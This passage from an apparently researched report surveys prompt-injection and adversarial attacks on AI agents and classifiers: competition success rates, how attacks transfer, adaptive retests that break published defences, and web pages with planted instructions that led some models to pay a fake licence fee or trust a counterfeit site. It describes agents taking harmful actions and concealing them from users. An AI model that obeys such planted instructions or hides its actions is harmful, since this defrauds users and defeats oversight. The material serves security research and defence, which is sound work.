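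The earlier *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was more alarming. It reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. Both findings can be true, because an attack may work reliably on one product and fail on most others.

Part of the explanation seems to be that the cars keep signs in memory after detecting them. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it, whereas one who wants the car to detect a nonexistent sign needs to succeed only once.

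Suppose a car's approach to a sign is divided into five stretches, and an attack has a 50 percent chance of working in each, independently of the others. The chance of hiding a real sign throughout is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. The chance of making a fake sign register at least once is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. Averaging the results over all the video frames would give 50 percent for both attacks.

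Wang and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to printed attacks on six research models. The hiding attacks worked in 39.1 percent of frames on average, but the calculated chance of hiding a sign from a car with a memory was 12.6 percent. For an attack that creates fake signs, the calculated chance was 64.2 percent. The tests on real cars covered only hiding attacks, so the 6.7 percent success rate does not measure how well the cars would resist fake signs.

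Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because every attack failed on the one car without it, and the car that two attacks fooled did have it. The manufacturers' recognition models may differ too much from the surrogates for the attacks to carry over, but Wang and colleagues could not inspect them to check.

The tests also had practical limits. The original code was not available, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks, although their versions did about as well as the originals or better on the models they were built for. With only three runs, an attack that worked a third of the time would still fail every time in about 30 percent of cases. All the driving took place on sunny afternoons on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. A car with a memory therefore had far more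 time to recognise the sign than it would on a real road, which probably made the hiding attacks look weaker.

The chatbot attacks face fewer obstacles than printed patches, which have to work through a camera, in changing light and from many distances. An uploaded picture reaches the product almost exactly as the attacker made it, and the chatbot usually gets only that one view. It can sometimes check the picture against other information, but the check must not depend on the altered pixels. Zhang and colleagues found that Google's reverse image search, given an altered portrait of one celebrity, returned results about another. An assistant that relied on that search would have found support for its mistake, but the assistant that read the headline and searched for the article corrected it.

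## Organised attack campaigns and the effect of repeated attempts

Unlike a test with a fixed set of altered pictures, a competition can measure how much persistence helps, because hundreds of people can attack the same models for weeks, see how each model responds and try again. The security company Gray Swan has run several such contests. In its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, held in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes, attackers generally had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of its answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

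Gray Swan wrote the study with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and US governments' AI institutes. Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models did best. However, participants could not favour one company's models, because the website replaced the models' names with aliases that differed for each participant.

### Two judges for each attack

Each of the 41 scenarios started partway through a conversation in which a user had given an agent an ordinary task. Participants could write one part of what the agent would read next. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker, who controls the text of a marketing message, has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with tools such as email or shopping accounts, 15 involved coding agents,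 and eight involved agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

A program called the tool judge checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by looking for the command that marks a specific email as read. A language model called the prompt judge then read the agent's actions and final answer, but not its reasoning or the attacker's text. It scored the answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and an attack had to score above 7 on all of them. One criterion, used in every scenario, was whether the agent concealed both the attack and the harmful action. In some scenarios, another was whether the agent misled the user about what it had done.

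Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the tool judge and two used only the prompt judge. Some of the 8,648 successes were therefore not checked for concealment.

The judges' separate results show that getting an agent to take the harmful action was the harder part, but many attacks that did so still failed because of what the agent's answer said. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and about 53 percent of those cases also satisfied the prompt judge, giving an overall attack success rate of 8.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action much less often, and only 23.7 percent of those cases satisfied the prompt judge. In the rest, its answer revealed signs of the attack or failed another criterion. An attacker who wants an irreversible action, such as a payment, may not care whether the user finds out afterwards. For that attacker,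 the success rate against Opus 4.5 would be about four times the overall rate of 0.5 percent.

Dziemian and colleagues did not test whether people would have noticed the attacks that passed. Users would probably have missed most of them, since a language model checking for signs of an attack probably detects more than a busy user would, and few participants in Li and colleagues' study noticed that an agent was compromised. But the attacks were hidden only from someone who read nothing except the answer. The harmful action was still in the agent's log, where the tool judge found it, although that program had been given exact instructions on what to look for.

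### What counted as an attempt

Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and submit the attempt for judging only if it looked promising. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634. The success rate was 3.2 percent per attempt and 12.8 percent per submission. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts in their main results, so their rates include many attempts that participants never submitted.

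Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's developer seemed to matter more than its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent on a difficult science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8 percent of the time. Across all models, the correlation between scores on that test and attack success rates was weak and could have been due to chance.

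Attacks worked in 4.8 percent of attempts on agents with tools, 3.1 percent on agents operating a computer and 2.5 percent on coding agents. The coding scenarios used transcripts of real coding sessions, while many of the others relied on simulated tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios looked more like the models' safety training. If so, the less realistic scenarios may have made the agents seem more vulnerable than they would be in real use.

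The attackers also had advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. They saw the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew which action they had to cause. Gray Swan asked the companies to switch off any separate filters. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them easier to attack. When Dziemian and colleagues later reran a set of successful attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks worked 35 percent of the time without reasoning and 30 percent with it.

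For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That is reasonable given the test conditions, but the rates also depend on who was attacking. They average over beginners and experts, and a small number of skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so better attackers could achieve higher rates under the same conditions. In another Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack got through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7 percent of the time, about nine times the rate for that model in the Arena.

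### From one attempt to hundreds

If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 39 percent chance of producing at least one success, and 500 have a 92 percent chance. Calculations like this are the basis for the common argument that a low success rate gives little protection against a persistent attacker.

The Arena results show that the calculation can exaggerate the effect of persistence. Dziemian and colleagues' results by model cover 37 scenarios, excluding four from a preliminary round. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 in these scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, 324 attempts would produce at least one success 80 percent of the time, so participants should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. Some scenarios probably received fewer attempts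 than others, which would explain part of the gap. But the roughly 60 successes all came from those 13 scenarios, so the chance of success probably varied a great deal too.

Suppose the chance of success was 1.42 percent per attempt in 13 scenarios and zero in the other 24, which still averages 0.5 percent. An attacker who faces one scenario chosen at random has a 27 percent chance of success after 100 attempts and 35 percent after 500. Further attempts add almost nothing, because by then the attacker has either succeeded or is in a scenario where nothing works. An attacker who can choose one of the 13 weak scenarios has a 76 percent chance after 100 attempts. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker looking for any weakness much more than one who needs a particular agent to take a particular action.

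The example uses zero only for simplicity. If the true success rate against a scenario were 0.2 percent, 324 independent attempts would all fail about half the time, so some of the 24 unbroken scenarios would probably have been broken with more attempts.

Tests that report success rates after different numbers of attempts show the same levelling off. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt and 63 percent with 100. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through a graphical interface. The table compares the measured rates with those expected if attempts were independent.

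| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | More than 99.9% |

If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6 percent after only eight attempts. Even so, a 63 or 79 percent chance of success is far too high for an agent with access to someone's bank account. Safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts to 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards.

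In the Arena, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line as attempts accumulated, even though participants should have become more successful as they learned from their failures. The number rose faster in some stretches, probably because someone had found an effective approach and reused it. Many scenarios could have remained unbroken despite the steady rise, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a participant who changed a few words of a working attack could succeed again in the same scenario.

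### Rerunning successful attacks

To measure how well attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues chose up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They reran these on the 13 original models and two others, omitting attacks that relied on images when a model could not process them. How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first worked on.

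| Model the attacks first worked on | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 44 to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1 to 5% on Opus 4.5, more than 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25 to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, one that many models share. A simpler possible explanation is that the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 transferred well because they came from the scenarios that were easiest to attack on any model. These attacks came from only 13 scenarios, and the researchers reran each attack in its original scenario. Comparing all the attacks within those 13 scenarios would help to separate the two explanations. Participants could also reuse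 on one model an idea that had worked on another, so some of the attacks may have been designed with several models in mind.

The results for Qwen are the most relevant to the strong form of the transfer claim. Qwen3 VL is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, inspect its parameters and attack it privately as often as they like. That makes it a natural surrogate, but none of the attacks taken from it worked on Opus 4.5. Because the 95 attacks they published from Qwen did not work on any closed model, Dziemian and colleagues were comfortable releasing them. Altered pictures transferred much better in some laboratory tests. An attacker can instead pay for access to the intended target and develop the attack there, although the company may notice.

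About 67 of the rerun attacks, or 2.5 percent, succeeded against Opus 4.5. That count includes at least half of the 44 attacks that had already succeeded against it. Attacks from other models succeeded at most 1.7 percent of the time.

Many attacks failed when they were rerun on the model where they had first worked. The success rate of these reruns was at least 50 percent for the Claude and GPT models, and about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL. Models choose their words partly at random, so a single success may be partly due to luck. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model and acknowledge that several runs would have given more reliable results.

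The reruns also show that the 0.5 percent figure for Opus 4.5 mostly reflects how many attempts it takes to find an attack, about 200 for each success. Once found, an attack works at least half the time in the same conversation. An attacker who searches privately and then uses only the finished attack might therefore succeed on the first try against a real victim, if the victim's conversation is similar enough to the one used in the search.

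Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the company's tests of that model, describes an attacker who sends one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises it. Attacks often failed when rerun on an identical conversation, and real users' conversations differ, which suggests that the email would compromise a smaller share of the agents. An attack that worked only 5 percent of the time would still compromise about 50 of them. But the thousand attempts are not independent, because they all use the same wording, and if the target model reliably ignores that wording, all of them may fail.

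Dziemian and colleagues also looked for universal attacks, which work in many scenarios with only small changes. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, that told the agent it was in a simulation. Between them, these attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If each attack succeeded against one model in one scenario, the group covered at most a third of the 189 possible combinations. The researchers also identified 27 general strategies, none of which did much better than average. The most successful, planting fake reasoning for the model to continue, worked in 4.3 percent of attempts, compared with 3.2 percent overall.

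### The larger competition of 2025

Gray Swan had already run a larger contest, described by Andy Zou and colleagues in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The success rate, about 3.4 percent, was close to the Arena's 3.2 percent, but the earlier contest did not require concealment and included direct attacks, in which the user tries to make an agent break its rules.

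Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones, breaching confidentiality 29.8 percent of the time compared with 7.8 percent, and producing prohibited content 15.9 percent of the time compared with 4.8 percent. All four rates are above the overall rate of 3.4 percent, so they probably leave out some attempts.

Zou and colleagues also tested a selection of attacks from the contest. Models broke the rules in 20 to 60 percent of the situations tested after one query, and the rate approached 100 percent after ten queries for most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. This is roughly what independent attempts would produce, since ten tries with a 20 percent chance each would succeed at least once 89 percent of the time. The models tested in 2025 therefore showed little of the levelling off seen in Opus 4.5, possibly because there were fewer situations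 in which almost no attack worked on them.

### Newer models and fixed sets of attacks

Gray Swan has repeated the Arena several times since. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. Developers now test their new models on a benchmark of attacks from these rounds and report the estimated chance that at least one of several attacks succeeds, averaged across scenarios.

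The table gives results published in September 2026 by Anthropic and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic used 1,804 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810, all from the first two quarters of the year. Newer versions of Fable and Astra have since appeared.

| Model | Estimated success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
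| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

In Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another company, and attacks on most of the others had a 24 to 53 percent chance of success. For Fable 5.1, the chance was 0.1 percent with one attempt and 0.7 percent with ten. Even with 15 attempts, the chance of success against Fable 5.1 was much lower than the chance of a single success against most of the models tested in 2025. Resistance has fairly clearly improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the scenarios and rules have changed.

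The Fable 5.1 figures rest on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs by Gray Swan. In 23 percent of the runs, one of Anthropic's filters for biology or cybersecurity handed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the results are for the two models combined. One of the five successes was against Opus 4.8. Attacks were most likely to succeed in computer use, where the chance of a success within 15 attempts was 4.1 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for coding and zero for other tools.

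Changing the benchmark can also change a model's score considerably. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0 percent attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September, the figure was 4.8 percent, but Anthropic had since added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, which probably explains most of the increase. A reader who compared the two figures without checking the test versions might conclude that the model had become less secure.

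The comparison between companies is only approximate for similar reasons. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's specific protections against prompt injection, whereas OpenAI says its version of Astra had safeguards enabled. Anthropic also excluded models that had been targets in the competitions, because attacks work better on the model they were designed for. The results may also be biased in favour of newer models, because after the first Arena, Gray Swan gave companies the attacks that had worked on their own models and on open-weight ones. If a company trained later models on those attacks, its models could do better on similar attacks without becoming equally resistant to new ones.

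Tests that use a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to the model, and Anthropic warns that they can give a false sense of security. It also uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failures. VentureBeat reported that Shade broke through Claude Opus 4.8 in 7.03 percent of single attempts in a coding environment, and in 2.09 percent with safeguards. In the first Arena, the average rate for coding agents was only 2.5 percent, even though most of the models were much less resistant. Shade attackers train on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and get many attempts at each one. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually do not know how the target is set up and risk detection with each attempt.

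OpenAI's internal test uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The success rate of its indirect attacks fell from 3.77 percent per attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 percent on Astra, an 18-fold reduction. The improvement on Gray Swan's benchmark was only about threefold, though the two results are not directly comparable because OpenAI's test counts single attempts and Gray Swan's counts any success in 15. OpenAI's test may also overstate the gain, because OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol succeeded only about 0.05 percent of the time, so indirect attacks were again more effective.

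According to The Decoder, no attack on Opus 5's browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. In its report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that its browser attacks were first developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and still succeed against newer models that lack additional safeguards. A result of zero successful attacks is therefore good evidence that the model and its safeguards together stop those attacks, but weaker evidence about attacks designed to get past both. Gray Swan announced a three-week public bounty in autumn 2026 that addresses this gap by inviting people to attack agents in the form companies deploy.

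## Detectors and other defences retested by adaptive attackers

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on a fixed list of known attacks. These attacks predate the defence, so they were not designed to get around it, and the researchers may have used similar attacks to design or train it. A low success rate shows that the defence stops the listed attacks, but it is much weaker evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who adapts to it. An adaptive test therefore lets someone study the defence and revise the attack after each failure.

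### Ten detectors of altered images

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten methods of detecting adversarial images, all from the previous year or so. They considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew every detail of it, and one who knew how its designers had trained it but could not inspect it.

Grosse and colleagues defended a digit classifier by adding an extra class for adversarial examples. The classifier flagged 98.5 percent of the examples from an attack that did not account for this defence. Carlini and Wagner then designed changes to the images to avoid both the extra class and the correct label, and succeeded every time. Their changes were on average only about 10 percent larger than those that fooled the unprotected classifier.

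Carlini and Wagner retested ten detectors, and all ten failed against an attacker who knew about them. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple pictures such as digits. Even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use, six were much less effective than their designers believed. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the detectors had picked up side effects of particular attack methods, which a different attack could avoid.

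Researchers broke further image defences in 2018 and 2020. Tramèr's proof that detecting altered pictures is nearly as hard as classifying them helps to explain why. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues retested eight defences that were meant to protect language models from indirect prompt injection in 2025, and that their adaptive attacks succeeded against each one more than half the time.

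### Twelve defences for language models

The largest retest came in October 2025 from a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Most had originally reported success rates near zero. The defences were of four kinds:

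- **Added wording.** Spotlighting marks off outside text from the user's request, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. A third defence, RPO, adds wording meant to stop jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks beat it 96 to 98 percent of the time.
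- **Training on known attacks.** Success against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, rose from 2 to 96 percent. Adaptive attacks beat two similar defences, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, in every case.
- **Separate filters.** These are models that look for attacks in what another model reads or writes. Adaptive attacks got past Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor more than 90 percent of the time, and past PIGuard 71 percent of the time.
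- **Secret checks.** MELON runs an agent a second time on a different task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. Attacks beat it 76 percent of the time without using any knowledge of the method and 95 percent with full knowledge. Data Sentinel, which tests whether outside text distracts a model from a hidden task, failed in every case.

The team tested eight of the defences on scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office and travel tasks while reading material with planted instructions. The table shows results for seven of these defences with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last column gives the adaptive-attack results for GPT-5 Mini.

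| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median tries before success | Adaptive attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
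| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

The widely quoted jump in attack success from 1 percent to more than 95 percent takes its 1 percent from a test of Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely reduced even the fixed attack's success rate. MELON and PIGuard are better examples of how testing with a fixed attack can mislead, because that attack never got past them on Gemini.

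The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini either, with or without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. Some defences did help against the adaptive attack. Spotlighting, for example, reduced the attack's success rate from 75 to 47 percent, a drop too large to be likely by chance across about 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini.

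The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants did not know which challenges included a defence, but they could watch the agent work and try again. Together they beat every challenge. Both people and the automated attack tried 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the automated attack succeeded in 69 percent and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 percent.

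The perfect score is therefore the combined result of many contestants, and some of their successes took many attempts. In the contest's challenges with GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2 to 1.4 percent of submissions worked, with or without a defence.

### Attackers with fewer attempts and less access

These attackers had advantages that many real ones lack. The automated attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new versions, could make up to 800 tries per scenario, and received a filter's confidence score after each try. Someone who sends a single email to a stranger's assistant gets no such feedback. A defence that made attacks take a hundred times more effort would be worth having even if a well-equipped laboratory could still beat it.

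Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows how a system is designed and has plenty of computing power. Some protections, such as encryption, remain secure against such an attacker because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of processors can beat in a day is not secure in that sense. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still block unsophisticated attacks.

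This is a good reason to reject the original claims of near-zero risk, but it doesn't show how well the defences protect against weaker attackers. The team's figures partly answer that. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a typical successful attack took 13 tries without a defence and 14 to 46 with one, so the defences added only 1 to 33 tries. The choice of model mattered more. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the attack broke 47 percent of the scenarios, half of them within about 74 tries, so an attacker limited to 74 tries would have broken slightly less than a quarter of all the scenarios.

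Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, studied an attacker with far fewer resources. A small language model running on one consumer graphics card made ten attempts at each harmful request, which took about four minutes. It attacked two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each tested undefended and with three defences.

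The first attempt succeeded about as often as attacks from a fixed list, within 7 percentage points in every case. By the tenth attempt, the success rate was 8 to 40 points above the fixed-list rate. Most of that increase came from trying again. Of 100 requests to the undefended Qwen model, attacks from the fixed list succeeded on 33, while an attacker with ten attempts succeeded on 70 without seeing the model's replies and on 72 when it could see them.

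For these models, a fixed test predicted fairly well how often an attacker would succeed with one attempt, but not with ten. It could also fail to show which defence was better. On Llama, jailbreaks from the fixed list beat a simple safety reminder 8 percent of the time and Spotlighting 7 percent. After ten adaptive attempts, the success rate was 16.3 percent against the reminder and 31.3 percent against Spotlighting.

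Newer agents show a similar gap. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 web tasks. The original planted instructions succeeded in 0.5 to 4 percent of the tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 30.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2 percent for GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95 percent for the other five. Against Sonnet 5, 40.6 percent of attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded, compared with 7.9 percent of those that had to change something in an application.

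Practising in private helps an attacker who gets only one chance against a victim, but only if they practise on the same system the victim uses. Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and replayed them once on Llama behind the same defence, and only 7 percent worked. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, likewise found that attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. Attacks developed on GPT-5 itself succeeded only about 5 percent of the time. An attacker with few attempts and no access to the same product will therefore probably fail against a strong model, with or without one of these defences.

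Better attacking models could change that. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 copies of a model work together on each attack, sharing notes and up to 320 tries. In November 2026 this Google DeepMind team reported results for 100 scenarios, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker:

| Target | Broken within 150 tries | Broken within 320 tries |
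|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |

The weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never broke Argon within 150 tries. When Argon was the attacker, the success rate more than doubled between 150 and 320 tries, so it had not levelled off as it did for some models in Gray Swan's tests. Attacks reused from Gray Swan's Arena had succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models, so this is a clear example of a fixed test missing a weakness.

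The results probably overstate the danger in one respect, because the attacker's goals were mostly harmless actions unrelated to the task, such as recording someone's blood pressure during tutoring, and a model might refuse something plainly harmful. Google also switched off the separate protections it puts around Gemini.

### Newer defences and their costs

No defence proposed since October 2025 appears to have survived a strong adaptive test by outsiders. Bayoumi and colleagues tested their own proposal, which adds safety wording to every request and then has the model check its answer in a fresh context. With ten attempts per request, attacks still succeeded on 45 percent of requests to Qwen and 11.7 percent of those to Llama. The defence also raised refusals of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, from 9.6 to 19.6 percent on Qwen and from 8 to 25.6 percent on Llama.

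A failed attack does not by itself show that a defence works. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for agents, tested the method against an existing adaptive attack, but in most set-ups the attack never had a success to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, because a better attack might have achieved a first success and improved from there.

Training against an attacker that keeps learning may do better than training on a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues noted that only training with freshly optimised attacks had made image classifiers meaningfully robust. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for language models. OpenAI rewards an attacking model for successful attacks and the defending models for resisting them while finishing their tasks, so both must keep improving. OpenAI used the resulting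 attacker to train GPT-5.6, but the team writes that robustness "remains far from solved".

An outside test supports that caution. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, tried 40 AgentDojo attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper version of the model, and none worked. They then rewrote the attacks so that they were closer to the user's task and changed what the agent wrote instead of which tools it used. Seven of the 40 new versions succeeded, although nobody had adjusted them in response to failures.

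The most promising alternative is to accept that planted text may mislead the model and use ordinary program code to restrict what the agent can do. CaMeL and Progent, both from spring 2025, took this approach before Nasr and colleagues' study. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, and Progent checks each action against a set of permissions. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan first, because their attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

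Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent with a small Qwen model. Progent cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack designed to fool the part of Progent that writes the permissions succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. However, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 45 to 26 percent, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a model. The security result is encouraging, but the team used one handwritten attack, which may have been weak, and works for LaunchSafe, a company that builds this kind of tool.

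Other tests disagree about how much defences improve security and how much they reduce task completion. In Chang and colleagues' 40 rewritten cases, only one attack got past CaMeL, but the agent completed 27.5 percent of its tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions, let three attacks through, and 90 percent of tasks still worked. *INFUSE* (2026) found no clear security gain from its own adaptations of CaMeL and Progent, and Progent cut the number of completed tasks by 64 to 75 percent on three of four models. Those adaptations may not work as well as the originals.

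CaMeL's designers had reported a much smaller drop in performance, with 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks completed compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why that figure may not apply elsewhere. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. Real tasks often do, for example when a checkout page tells the agent to log in first. In a new benchmark where every task required such a change, CaMeL blocked much of the legitimate work, and several filters removed so many helpful instructions that agents could complete almost no tasks.

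A narrower restriction can hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a check in ordinary program code that examined each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can reliably search for a known password, but it has no comparable way to recognise a misleading summary or a payment the user didn't want.

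## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

The attackers described so far were researchers, contestants and programs, nearly all working with permission. Criminals attack outside any organized test, so no one records every attempt or counts the failures. The evidence comes from security companies, incident reports and the press, which use the word "attack" for findings of very different strength. Some investigators have found planted instructions, which show only that somebody tried, while some researchers have made attacks work on real products, which shows that harm was possible. Companies have only occasionally confirmed that an attacker succeeded and that something was stolen or altered.

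### Instructions planted in web pages

Google searched for prompt injections in several versions of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. A program picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, then Google used its model Gemini to check whether the text seemed out of place, and people reviewed the results. The phrase search alone was of little use because most of the pages it found were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

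Most of the genuine instructions were not criminal. Some site owners told assistants to change their tone as a joke, to add context to a summary or to recommend the owner's business. Others wanted to keep AI systems away, and one sent them to a page that never finished loading. Google also found a few instructions to steal data and some to delete the user's files. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks, and they did not use the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

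The number of malicious pages Google found rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the page counts, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The search was limited to known phrases and left out most social media.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which the security company Zscaler published around the start of July 2026, describes two campaigns with a clearer criminal purpose. In one, a site posing as software documentation contained hidden instructions for visiting agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence with a card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler found ten code repositories from the same attacker, each linked to a similar site. In the other, a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained hidden instructions for models to treat the fake site's address as the official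 one. Zscaler did not explain how it found the sites or what period its search covered.

To test whether the instructions could work, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The imitation DeBank site was less effective, and no model accepted it when the agent could compare it with the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the imitation when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

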